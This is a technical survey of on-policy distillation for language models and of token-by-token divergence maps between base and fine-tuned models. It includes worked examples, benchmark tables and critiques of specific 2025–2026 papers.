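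On-policy distillation trains the student on text that the student wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to two papers from 2023. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, minimizes KL(student||teacher) with a reinforcement-learning algorithm. GKD, by Agarwal and colleagues, can mix student-written text with fixed text and works with several divergences.

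### From teacher probabilities to rewards

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, uses a simple version of the algorithm:

1. The student writes several responses to each prompt, and the program saves the probability that the student gave to each token.
2. The teacher runs once over each response and computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens.
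3. The program gives every token a reward, which is log teacher minus log student.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely, in proportion to the reward.
5. The updated student writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

For example, suppose the prompt is "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" and the student wrongly adds first, writing "5 × 4 = 20".

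| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| × | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| = | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the token where the student went wrong. The wrong answer gets a slightly positive reward, because 20 is the right way to continue "5 × 4 =". Thinking Machines Lab saw the same pattern when a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalized the phrases that began the mistaken reasoning but not the final answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the whole response one reward based on whether the answer was correct, without locating the error.

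The rewards in the table add up to −3.43, so this response gives a sampled-token estimate of 3.43 nats for KL(student||teacher). Maximizing the expected reward is the same as minimizing that divergence.

If the student already matches the teacher, every reward is exactly zero and the weights do not change. Training on the model's own sampled text can still change them, because the expected gradient is zero at the start but the gradient from each batch is noisy. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own responses, this noise moved the weights and the model got worse at following instructions.

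The method has trouble with tokens that the student hardly ever writes. With s for the student's probabilities and t for the teacher's, as before, the average gradient for token j's logit over the student's draws is

$$s_j\left[\log\frac{s_j}{t_j}-\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})\right],$$

which vanishes as s<sub>j</sub> goes to zero. Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the student gives the second one only 0.001. The gradient for that token is −0.007, whereas with forward KL it would be −0.499. This is why Thinking Machines Lab usually trains the student on text from a stronger model first, so that it at least sometimes writes what the teacher would write.

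### Scores and compute

The experiment replicated a result from Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report (2025). Qwen's researchers took an 8-billion-parameter model they had already distilled on fixed text and improved it with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
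|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on fixed text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from a reasoning model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company presents Qwen3-32B as the teacher but says in a side note that it used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Its compute figures are still based on the larger teacher.

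The company estimates that reaching 70% with more fixed text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether one counts the compute used to generate that text. It extrapolated a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million and did not run the larger training. It did not run the reinforcement learning either, and used Qwen's figure of about 68%. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference between 68% and 70% is less than one problem.

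In a second, more direct comparison of the methods, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's score in under 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. The company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute. That estimate excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so it applies only to copying a skill that some model already has.

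Developers have adopted the method quickly. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2026 technical reports on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 among those describing on-policy distillation or a close variant. It also cites the DeepSeek-V4 report as finding that full-vocabulary distillation can work better than the sampled-token version.

### The student's text or the direction of the loss?

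On-policy distillation usually changes both the source of the prefixes and the direction of the divergence. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* varies them separately. It distills 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones, using medical questions, science questions and an arithmetic game called Countdown. With three training runs per setting, the best average accuracy was 72% for students trained on student-written text and 73% for those trained on teacher-written text.

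The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL reached 71–73% with either prefix source and either learning rate. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and did better on student-written text. The gradients help explain this. Each logit's forward-KL gradient, s<sub>j</sub> − t<sub>j</sub>, lies between −1 and 1. The reverse-KL gradient contains log(s<sub>j</sub>/t<sub>j</sub>), which can be very large if the student favors a token that the teacher gives almost no probability.

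Student-written text did raise accuracy by 10–15% in both directions on a harder version of Countdown that the students had not trained on. But the advantage did not reliably persist after further reinforcement learning.

The teacher's responses in these tasks average only 94–135 tokens, and exposure bias should matter more in long responses. On mathematics problems with responses of about 620 tokens, reverse KL on student-written text scored highest, but the researchers ran each setting only once. So the evidence against an advantage for student-written text is good for short answers but weak for long reasoning, where developers mostly use the method.

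### Why differentiating an estimate can go wrong

In step 4, the program treats the reward as a fixed number and multiplies it by the gradient of the token's log-probability. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* shows that using an estimate of the KL divergence as the loss and letting the software differentiate it usually gives the wrong gradient, even when the estimate itself is unbiased.

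A change in the student's weights affects the divergence by changing each token's log ratio and how often the student samples that token. The gradient that the software computes from a token already sampled accounts only for the change in the log ratio.

Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the teacher gives each 0.5. The table shows the average gradient for the first token's logit when a program differentiates each estimator.

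| Formula | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Sampled-token estimator | 0 |
| Ratio-corrected estimator | 0.200 |
| Half the squared log ratio | 0.178 |
| Exact KL(student\|\|teacher) | 0.178 |
| Exact KL(teacher\|\|student) | 0.200 |

For the sampled-token estimator, the gradient is 0.3 when the student draws the first token and −0.7 when it draws the second. The average is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The teacher's probabilities don't affect the gradient because they are constants in the formula, so training with this loss only adds noise to the weights. In the paper's test on distributions over 100 options, the divergence went up.

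The ratio-corrected estimator gives the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(teacher‖student). The useful part of that gradient comes entirely from the correction term, which Schulman added to reduce noise. The half squared log ratio, Schulman's k2, gives the right gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence. Computing the exact sum over the vocabulary also gives the right gradient at each prefix, because the software differentiates the student's probabilities that weight the sum.

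The paper points to code with these problems in widely used reinforcement-learning libraries. The mistake matters more when the models are further apart. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on mathematics with a KL penalty that kept it close to its starting point, the ratio-corrected loss worked about as well as the correct gradient. When a 70-billion-parameter model was distilled into an 8-billion-parameter one, the ratio-corrected loss barely lowered KL(student||teacher), while the correct token-level gradient lowered it steadily.

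### Counting later tokens

Even a correct token-level gradient omits the effect of a token on the prefixes that follow. Write r<sub>t</sub> for the reward of token t. The token-level and sequence-level updates are

$$\sum_t r_t\,\nabla\log s(y_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_t\Big(\sum_{u\ge t} r_u\Big)\nabla\log s(y_t),$$

where s(y<sub>t</sub>) is the student's probability for the token it wrote. In the sequence-level update, each token also gets credit or blame for every later reward.

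Suppose a student and its teacher both choose method A or method B for a problem with equal probability. The student carries out A perfectly, but makes mistakes with B that lower the reward by 4 nats. The choice of method itself has a reward of zero either way, so the token-level update only pushes the student to correct its mistakes after B, while the sequence-level update also makes B less likely. Either update can produce a perfect copy of the teacher if the student can learn B, but if the student is too small to learn it, only the sequence-level update makes the student prefer A.

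The sequence-level update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the sequence-level divergence, but it is much noisier than the token-level update. Fu and colleagues show that, if rewards and gradients are bounded, the worst-case bound on the variance grows with the square of the response length for the token-level update and with the fourth power of the length for the sequence-level update. In a toy task where a small network moves a point along a line toward a target, the token-level update worked, but giving full weight to later rewards often made the point drift away.

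The distillation from 70 to 8 billion parameters gave the opposite result. The sequence-level update lowered the divergence faster than the best token-level one, especially with techniques to reduce its variance. One such technique subtracts the average log ratio of the other responses in the batch from each response's log ratio. Thinking Machines Lab, however, tried counting later rewards and saw no improvement.

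These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues tested the sequence-level update on a toy model rather than a language model, and their argument is about responses of up to 16,000 tokens. The Llama experiment used ordinary mathematics problems, whose answers were probably much shorter, and it measured the divergence, not test scores. For short responses, the sequence-level update looks like the better way to lower the sequence-level divergence, but it is still unclear whether it produces a better student.

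### One token, a few tokens or the whole vocabulary

The reward for a single sampled token is also an unbiased but noisy estimate. Developers can reduce the noise by using more of the teacher's probabilities.

| Version | Bias at a given prefix | Noise from the next token | Teacher probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | none | high | 1 |
| Top K, rescaled to add up to 1 | ignores differences outside the K tokens | none if the set is fixed by the prefix | K |
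| Full vocabulary | none | none | about 100,000 |

Fu and colleagues studied how the sampled-token version fails, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student and OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher. Most tokens got negative rewards, so the few positive ones had a large influence. The teacher also rewarded useless text. Once the student began repeating a word such as "wait", the teacher gave further repetitions a high probability because the repetitive prefix predicted more repetition. The two models also sometimes split the same marker into different tokens, so the student lost reward even when it wrote the same text the teacher would have written.

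Their alternative computes KL(student||teacher) over the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, after rescaling both distributions to sum to 1. It also stops the student from sampling very unlikely tokens. "Masked" in the table means training ignored the problematic markers. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests, on which the student started at 28.2 and the teacher scored 56.0. In the mixed setting, the student also learned to carry out household tasks in a text game.

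| Loss | Mathematics only | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| Sampled token, masked | 40.7 | 36.6 |
| Teacher's top 32 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Teacher's top 32, masked | 41.5 | 38.6 |

In the mathematics-only setting, masking a few markers accounts for 4.3 of the 5.3 points gained. The paper's headline 19.8% improvement is the rise in the average score from 34.8 to 41.7 in mixed training. More than half of that rise comes from six additional problems solved on AIME 2024, which counts for a fifth of the average despite having only 30 problems. In a separate test on AIME 2024 with 32 attempts per problem, the restriction on unlikely tokens raised the top-32 loss's score from 17.7 to 23.6, overtaking the sampled-token version, which rose from 20.4 to 21.6.

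Training collapsed without rescaling. A likely reason is that each unscaled term has the form s log(s/t), which is lowest when the student's probability s is 1/e, or about 37%, of the teacher's probability t. A student can therefore lower the loss by moving 63% or more of its probability to tokens outside the teacher's top 32. Truncating forward KL instead inflates the student's probabilities for the tokens that remain.

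Fu and colleagues also tried Zhang and Ba's correction, which removes the bias by adding a sampled term for the tokens outside the top K. With the teacher's top tokens, the corrected version scored 38.1 in mathematics-only training and 33.7 in mixed training, both lower than the biased version's scores.

Li and colleagues found less reason to use more than one token per position when they distilled JustRL-1.5B into R1-Distill-1.5B, the model it was trained from with reinforcement learning. A single sampled token worked about as well as the top 4, 16 or 64, and only the top-1 version was clearly worse. The two models share a tokenizer and a style of reasoning, so the sampled-token version avoids most of the problems that Fu and colleagues saw. It is a reasonable choice for closely related models but riskier when the teacher has different habits or formatting.

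### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, R1-Distill-1.5B closed more than 80% of the gap between the two models. It didn't improve at all with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, even though that model is larger and scores slightly better than JustRL-1.5B.

Li and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation needs a teacher that has "thinking patterns" compatible with the student's and abilities that the student's earlier training did not provide. They measure compatibility by the overlap between the two models' 16 most probable tokens at each position. In successful runs, the overlap rose from 72% to 91%, and the shared tokens carried 97–99% of the probability. Training on the shared tokens alone worked about as well as training on all of the student's top 16.

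Li and colleagues tested the requirement that the teacher have new abilities by running distillation in reverse. With JustRL-1.5B as the student and its ancestor R1-Distill-1.5B as the teacher, the student lost everything that reinforcement learning had added. Using R1-Distill-7B as the teacher had almost exactly the same effect, even though that model scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. They infer that the two teachers are indistinguishable from the student's side.

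The similar training curves make this plausible but don't prove it, because two different teachers could lower a student's score to the same level. A direct test would measure the KL divergence between the two teachers on the student's responses. It is also hard to tell in advance whether a teacher has "new abilities" to teach. R1-Distill-7B solves many problems that R1-Distill-1.5B can't, and the main evidence that it has nothing new to teach is that the student didn't learn from it.

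Two remedies worked when the styles differed. The first was to fine-tune the Qwen3-1.7B student on 200,000 responses from its Qwen3-4B teacher before distillation, which raised the initial overlap and improved the final scores. The second was to use prompts from the teacher's training, or just the same wording of the instructions. But prompts from the teacher's training made the student's predictions less varied, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in other prompts.

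Long responses can also make training unstable. With R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, training worked best when responses were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, it became unstable late in training, and at 15,000 the instability started at the end of the responses and spread toward the beginning. In another test, a teacher took over partway through the student's long responses. It was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. The test used only responses longer than 16,000 tokens, many of which had probably gone badly wrong, so the advantage may shrink more slowly in ordinary responses. Still, a teacher that can no longer correct a response by continuing it probably gives poor guidance on the next token.

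### Where the teacher is unsure

At some positions many continuations are reasonable, and a good student should keep several of them likely. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) used the entropy, or spread, of each model's predictions to measure how often this happens. In responses to AIME problems, the entropy was at least 1 nat at 18.5% of positions for the teacher, Qwen3-8B, but at only 6.8% for a distilled student with 1.7 billion parameters.

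*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* attributes the loss of diversity (lower entropy) after on-policy distillation to reverse KL at each token rather than to student-written text. It also proves that forward KL pushes the student's entropy above the teacher's.

Jin and colleagues argue that reverse KL also gives unstable signals where the teacher is unsure. In a toy test with 80 tokens, the student's top choice changed 84 times during training with an uncertain teacher and 7 times with a confident one. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because the student samples only from its own top ten tokens and each update changes only the sampled token's logit. The uncertain teacher gives any ten tokens at most about half of its probability. So even if the student copies the teacher's proportions among its top ten exactly, every token gets the same reward, about −0.7 or lower, and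 each draw pushes the sampled token down until another replaces it. In a full policy-gradient update, a constant reward has no effect on average.

Their remedy keeps the reverse-KL reward at every position and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, which is about 15–20% of positions. The table shows the gains over ordinary on-policy distillation, in percentage points, averaged over six mathematics tests with eight sampled responses per problem.

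| Student | Average accuracy | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.16 | +1.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.99 | +2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.80 | +5.05 |

One would expect the larger gains in the last column if the student kept more of the teacher's approaches. Rewarding high entropy alone gave similar entropy but mostly lower scores, so which alternatives the student keeps seems to matter. The evidence for choosing positions by entropy is less clear. Adding forward KL at every position scored within about 2.5 points of choosing positions by entropy on each of the four tests reported for average accuracy, and did better on one measure. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* likewise found that forward KL gave more correct answers over ten attempts when accuracy on a single attempt was about equal.

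### What a falling divergence shows

During on-policy distillation, developers can plot the estimated KL(student||teacher) at each step. If it falls, the student's predictions have moved closer to the teacher's on the text that the student now writes. Whether the student has also become more skilled depends partly on the teacher. When the teacher was an RL-trained version of the same model, the divergence fell to near zero and the student's AIME score rose to match the teacher's, but in the reverse-distillation runs, moving toward the teacher made the student worse.

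The size of the divergence is a poor predictor of how much a student can learn from a given teacher. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the student learned nothing from R1-Distill-7B, even though that run started with a much smaller loss than the successful run with JustRL-1.5B. Choosing the teacher with the lowest initial divergence would have selected R1-Distill-7B.

The per-token average can also fall because the responses get worse. Suppose a response has 200 tokens with an average log ratio of 0.1 nats, then repeats itself for 1,800 tokens with an average of 0.001. The repetition cuts the average from 0.1 to 0.011, although the total rises from 20 to 21.8 nats. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value means that the behavior is likely under the teacher. That holds for the total over a response, which includes the log ratio of the token that starts the loop,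 but not for the per-token average. The token-level update also doesn't penalize that token for the log ratios of later tokens.

The average KL per token can be low even when the student clearly behaves differently from the teacher. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* reports an experiment in which the teacher was instructed to reason in Spanish. Students trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly kept answering in English, while students trained with the other three combinations of KL direction and prefix source switched almost completely to Spanish. The paper suggests that the teacher still predicts English after an English prefix. If the teacher began only one in 1,000 responses in English, a student's English opening would add 6.9 nats to the total but only 0.07 to the average over 100 tokens.

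Finally, the student's text changes during training, so two points on the training curve are measured on different prefixes. To separate changes in the text from changes in the student's predictions, a developer can save responses from an early version of the student and compute the full-vocabulary divergence from the teacher on those responses for both the early and late versions. If the divergence falls on the training curve but not on the saved responses, the student has mainly changed what it writes. The developer still has to test the student on new problems, with several attempts at each, to find out whether it can solve more of them.

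## Token-by-token comparisons of a base model and its fine-tuned version

An average divergence doesn't show which tokens it comes from. Researchers who want to know what fine-tuning changed often look at the token-level divergences one by one:

1. Choose a text, usually a response that the fine-tuned model wrote.
2. Run both models over the same tokens and save their next-token distributions.
3. Compute the divergence at each position.
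4. Color the text by divergence or rank the positions, and read the highest ones in context.

The KL method in diffing-toolkit, an open-source set of programs for comparing models, follows this pattern. So do the KL dashboards in a post on sparse autoencoders trained on activation differences. (A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features that a person can try to interpret.)

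Suppose a fine-tuned chat model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Sure! The capital of France is Paris." The table shows a possible token-by-token comparison for this answer, assuming that at each position the two models divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions.

| Token | Base model's probability | Fine-tuned model's probability | KL(fine-tuned\|\|base) |
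|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.02 | 0.90 | 3.20 |
| ! | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| The | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| capital | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| of, France, is | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Paris | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.002 |

"Sure" accounts for 92% of the total of 3.46 nats. Fine-tuning changed how the answer opens but hardly affected its content about France, and the total alone would not show this.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

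*Sparse but Critical* applies this procedure to the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. One version used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and gives unlikely tokens more room to gain probability. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter constraints. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024, and the team computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model at every position. The last three rows of the table cover only positions where this divergence exceeded 0.1 nats.

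| | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 (base model: 8%) | 26% | 45% |
| Positions with near-zero divergence | over 98% | over 83% |
| Trained model's top token was already the base model's top token | about 30% | about 30% |
| Trained model's top token was in the base model's top three | over 90% | over 80% |
| Trained model's top token had a base probability below 1% | almost none | about 5% |

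Both models improved a lot while most of their predictions stayed nearly the same. But DAPO's 17% of positions is about one token in six, so "sparse" describes SimpleRL better.

DAPO and SimpleRL differ in several ways, so the team also ran a more controlled comparison. It trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, varying only the limit above which an update stops raising a token's probability. The limit was 20% above the token's probability under the model that generated the text for one copy, and 28% above it for the other. The 20% limit changed fewer positions but produced larger divergences at the most affected ones, so the share of changed positions and the size of the largest changes can move in opposite directions.

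The team also measured the 28% copy's divergence from the base model at every checkpoint, using text from the final one. The divergence rose throughout training, fastest at the positions where it was already highest. However, text from the final checkpoint contains the choices that training made more likely, so it is a biased sample for judging earlier checkpoints.

### Where the changes occur

In both 32-billion-parameter models, the divergence averaged over many responses was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly toward the end. *Sparse but Critical* links the early peak to the choice of approach, and the later rise to the format of the answer and the decision to stop. Large divergences can still appear anywhere in a single response.

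Earlier studies of chat models had found that fine-tuning changed few token choices, mostly near the beginning of the response. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues looked up how the base model ranked each token the chat model had chosen. Most tokens were also the base model's first choice, and the exceptions were often stylistic, such as greetings and disclaimers. The differences became smaller as the response went on.

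In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared a safety-trained model with its base model on harmful answers that neither model had written. The divergence between the two models was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. A plausible reason is that safety training mainly teaches a model to begin with a refusal. Once the text contains several words of a harmful answer, the trained model predicts the continuation much as the base model does.

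An early peak can thus come from a greeting, a refusal or the choice of a mathematical method, and neither the position nor the token alone distinguishes them. In the DAPO responses, tokens at high-divergence positions included function words, reasoning terms and fragments of equations, while numerals and operators dominated the low-divergence positions. "The" was among the most frequent high-divergence tokens because it is common, but the great majority of its occurrences had low divergence.

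Much of a mathematical response is also easy to predict. After "3 × 4 =", any competent model gives nearly all its probability to "12", so fine-tuning has little room to change the prediction. Consistent with this, most low-divergence positions in *Sparse but Critical* had low entropy. The share of unchanged positions therefore partly reflects how predictable the text is. To separate this from the effect of fine-tuning, a researcher could report the share only among positions where the base model was uncertain.

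The base model's uncertainty alone doesn't determine which predictions training changes, though. SimpleRL's large changes fell mostly where the base model was unsure, but DAPO also changed predictions the base model had been confident about. The 28% limit produced more changes to these confident predictions than the 20% limit did.

### How the threshold and truncation affect the count

Counting changed positions requires a threshold. The Qwen Pilot Team often calls a Jensen–Shannon divergence high if it exceeds 0.1 nats. If the probabilities of two possible tokens move from 50% each to 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.089 nats, which is below that threshold even though one token is now about seven times as likely as the other. Reporting the whole distribution of divergences, as the team does with histograms and percentile curves, avoids this problem.

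The team usually computed the divergence after top-p truncation at 0.7. Truncation keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 70%, discards the rest and rescales what remains. The team sampled the responses the same way, so the measure reflects what the models can produce under that setting. But truncation can hide a large change or exaggerate a tiny one, as two examples with two possible tokens show.

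| First token's probability, base → trained | Divergence without truncation | Divergence with truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 72% → 99% | 0.089 | 0 |
| 69% → 71% | 0.0002 | 0.12 |

In the first row, one token alone reaches 70% under both models, so truncation makes their distributions identical. In the second, reaching 70% takes both tokens under the base model but only one under the trained model, so truncation turns a negligible change into one above the threshold of 0.1.

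To check whether such effects could explain the overall result, the team recomputed the divergences from estimates of the full distributions and separately sampled responses at top-p values of 0.8 and 0.9. In every case, the divergence remained near zero at most positions. The pattern also appeared on AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond science questions, and training data, and in a Qwen3-8B model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Truncation is therefore unlikely to explain the sparsity. It could still change the ranking of individual positions, so anyone interpreting the highest-ranked positions should check them with the full distributions and compare their values with the noise floor.

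### Whose text the models read

The robustness checks all use text that the trained model wrote. This text is suitable for finding where the base model would have to change to imitate the trained model, but it rarely contains the prefixes where the base model goes wrong. For example, if the base model often gets stuck in a loop and training has removed this behavior, the two models may disagree strongly inside a loop. The map wouldn't show that disagreement because the trained model's responses would contain hardly any loops.

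The token-swapping experiments in *Sparse but Critical* suggest that the divergence between two models depends on the text used to measure it. In these experiments, one model generates the response, and the other supplies the next token wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold. When the base model generated most of the tokens and SimpleRL supplied the rest, the divergence exceeded 0.03 at 7.6% or more of positions on AIME 2024. On SimpleRL's own responses, fewer than 2% of positions had more than a near-zero divergence.

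Some of that gap may come from the averaging. The swapping percentages are computed for each response, so short and long responses count equally, but in a count over all positions, most of the positions come from long responses. A cleaner test would be to generate responses to the same prompts with each model, compute the divergence on both sets and average both in the same way. If the changes are sparse on the trained model's text but common on the base model's, then training has changed many predictions in contexts that the trained model seldom produces.

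### What it means to have been in the top three

*Sparse but Critical* concludes that reinforcement learning mainly reorders tokens the base model already ranked highly and seldom introduces new ones. At high-divergence positions, the trained model's top token was usually among the base model's top three. At about 30% of these positions, both models had the same top token and only the probabilities differed.

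Token-by-token comparisons are good evidence about single tokens but weaker evidence about whole responses. Suppose a solution depends on 50 choices, and at each one the trained model picks the right token with probability 0.8 and the base model does so with probability 0.2. Even if every right token is among the base model's top three, the trained model is 4<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, times as likely to make all 50 choices correctly. A base model that could in principle write such a solution may therefore never do so.

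Top-p sampling can exclude a token that the base model ranks second or third, depending on the experiment's settings. If the base model gives "So" 75% and "Wait" 15%, then at a top-p of 0.7 it will always write "So", even though "Wait" is its second choice.

The 5% of cases with a base probability below 1% could still occur several times in a response. In the swapping experiment with DAPO on AIME 2025, an average of at least 230 positions per response exceeded the threshold of 0.1. If the same 5% applied there, a response would contain about a dozen top tokens to which the base model gave a probability below 1%. This estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different problems and different text. The team notes that these unusual promotions may matter for reasoning.

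### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict given responses, using the same loss as for hard targets in distillation. The Qwen Pilot Team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model differed from the base model at many more positions than the DAPO model did, and the divergence stayed high throughout the response. When its top token differed from the base model's, that token was also more often outside the base model's top three than it was for the DAPO model.

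Supervised fine-tuning also changed the weights more than reinforcement learning did, with equal amounts of data and equal numbers of steps. The team divided the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights by the summed sizes of the old and new weights. For Qwen2.5-32B, the result was 0.0014 after reinforcement learning and 0.0035 after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 0.0014 and 0.0094.

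Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tried to make the comparison fairer by training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems with both methods. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, either with or without its long "thinking" text. For reinforcement learning, they used only the right answers, to determine the reward. The table compares the reinforcement-learning model with the model fine-tuned on solutions without thinking.

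| Difference from the base model | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL divergence on instructions (IFEval) | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Average shift in a token's rank | 0.98 | 10.6 |

The KL divergences differ by a factor of about four on mathematics and fifteen on unrelated instructions, so the supervised model changed a lot even on text far from its training data. The paper doesn't state the direction of the divergence, which limits comparisons with figures from other studies.

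The rank shift is the difference between a token's ranks under the two models, measured on tokens that the fine-tuned model wrote. Its average is sensitive to extreme values. One token that the fine-tuned model ranks first and the base model ranks 5,001st adds 10 to the average over 500 tokens. An average of 10.6 could therefore come from many modest shifts or a few very large ones. Huan and colleagues also plotted the shifts by position and found substantial shifts at many positions after supervised fine-tuning, but only a few small ones after reinforcement learning.

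Their two worked examples are less informative. In one, the prompt asks for a resignation email, and 14 tokens changed rank in the reinforcement-learning model's reply, compared with 158 in a supervised model's. But the supervised model got stuck repeating itself and wrote well over 3,000 tokens, while the other reply has roughly 300. The changed tokens are therefore about 5% of the reinforcement-learning model's reply and under 5% of the supervised model's. A better reading is that the supervised model failed to finish the task. The percentages are of little use, since repeated text is easy for both models to predict.

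Both studies find that supervised fine-tuning changes the model far more than reinforcement learning does, but neither isolates the reason. Huan and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times as high for supervised fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning. More importantly, the supervised models learned from another model's text, while reinforcement learning reinforces responses that the model wrote itself. Words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" appear often among the shifted tokens in the supervised replies, which suggests that part of the difference comes from the writing style of the model that supplied the solutions. To test the training method alone, researchers would fine-tune the base model on its own correct solutions, use the same learning rate in the runs being compared, and measure every model on the same texts, because most of these comparisons measure each fine-tuned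 model on its own writing.

### Different measures with the same name

Some studies report a "KL" or "Jensen–Shannon" divergence between token distributions but compute something quite different from these maps. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned Llama models to answer factual questions and measured the divergence only at the first token of the answer. They took the fine-tuned model's ten highest logits and the original model's logits for the same ten tokens, applied softmax to each set separately, and computed KL(fine-tuned||original) between the results.

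They did this because the original model gives a lot of probability to words such as "the" and "a" at the start of an answer. In the full divergence, a drop in the probability of these words could hide changes in the facts. But the rescaled measure ignores how much probability the ten tokens have in total. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives ten city names 99% and the original model gives them 33%, while the relative probabilities within the ten, and within the remaining tokens, are the same in both models. The full divergence is 1.05 nats, but the rescaled one is zero. The rescaled divergence is reasonable for studying which city the model considers most likely, but it is the wrong measure for finding out whether fine-tuning changed how the model begins an answer.

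The top-K measure with a bucket for the remaining tokens would give the full 1.05 nats here. Two researchers could both report using the "top ten tokens" and get opposite results from the same models.

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a Jensen–Shannon divergence to track how quickly the wording of eight Qwen models' answers changes during further training on German medical text. At each checkpoint, it compares the distribution of the model's output tokens with that of the original model on a set of medical instructions. This comparison does not rely on another model as a judge.

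The shift reached 90% of its eventual size after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy on multiple-choice questions. These medians cover only the models whose curves clearly leveled off, five for the shift and six for accuracy. Doll and colleagues conclude that the surface form of the answers settles early. An overall comparison of output tokens is a sensible way to study surface form, but it can't replace a comparison after each prefix.

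Pooling tokens over many answers can hide even complete disagreement between two models. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for half of a set of questions and "no" for the other half, and one model is always right while the other is always wrong. Both answer "yes" half the time, so the divergence between their pooled token counts is zero, even though the Jensen–Shannon divergence on each question is at its maximum of 0.69 nats. A reader therefore needs to know whether a study computed the divergence after each prefix and then averaged, or pooled the tokens first.

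### From where to why

Even a map computed from full distributions after every prefix shows only where two models differ. KL divergence doesn't show which tokens gained or lost probability, so the large value at "Sure" in the answer about France could come from training on friendly replies or from training that only discouraged the base model's usual opening. Listing the tokens with the largest gains and losses at each high-divergence position is a first step toward an explanation.

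The same value can also have causes earlier in the text. If a fine-tuned model has started an answer in an unusual format, the two models' predictions may differ for several tokens because the base model doesn't yet recognize the format. The later divergences don't each correspond to something separate that the fine-tuned model learned. A researcher can test this by giving the base model an example of the format in the prompt and computing the map again. Divergences that disappear probably arose because the format was unfamiliar to the base model, while those that remain need another explanation.

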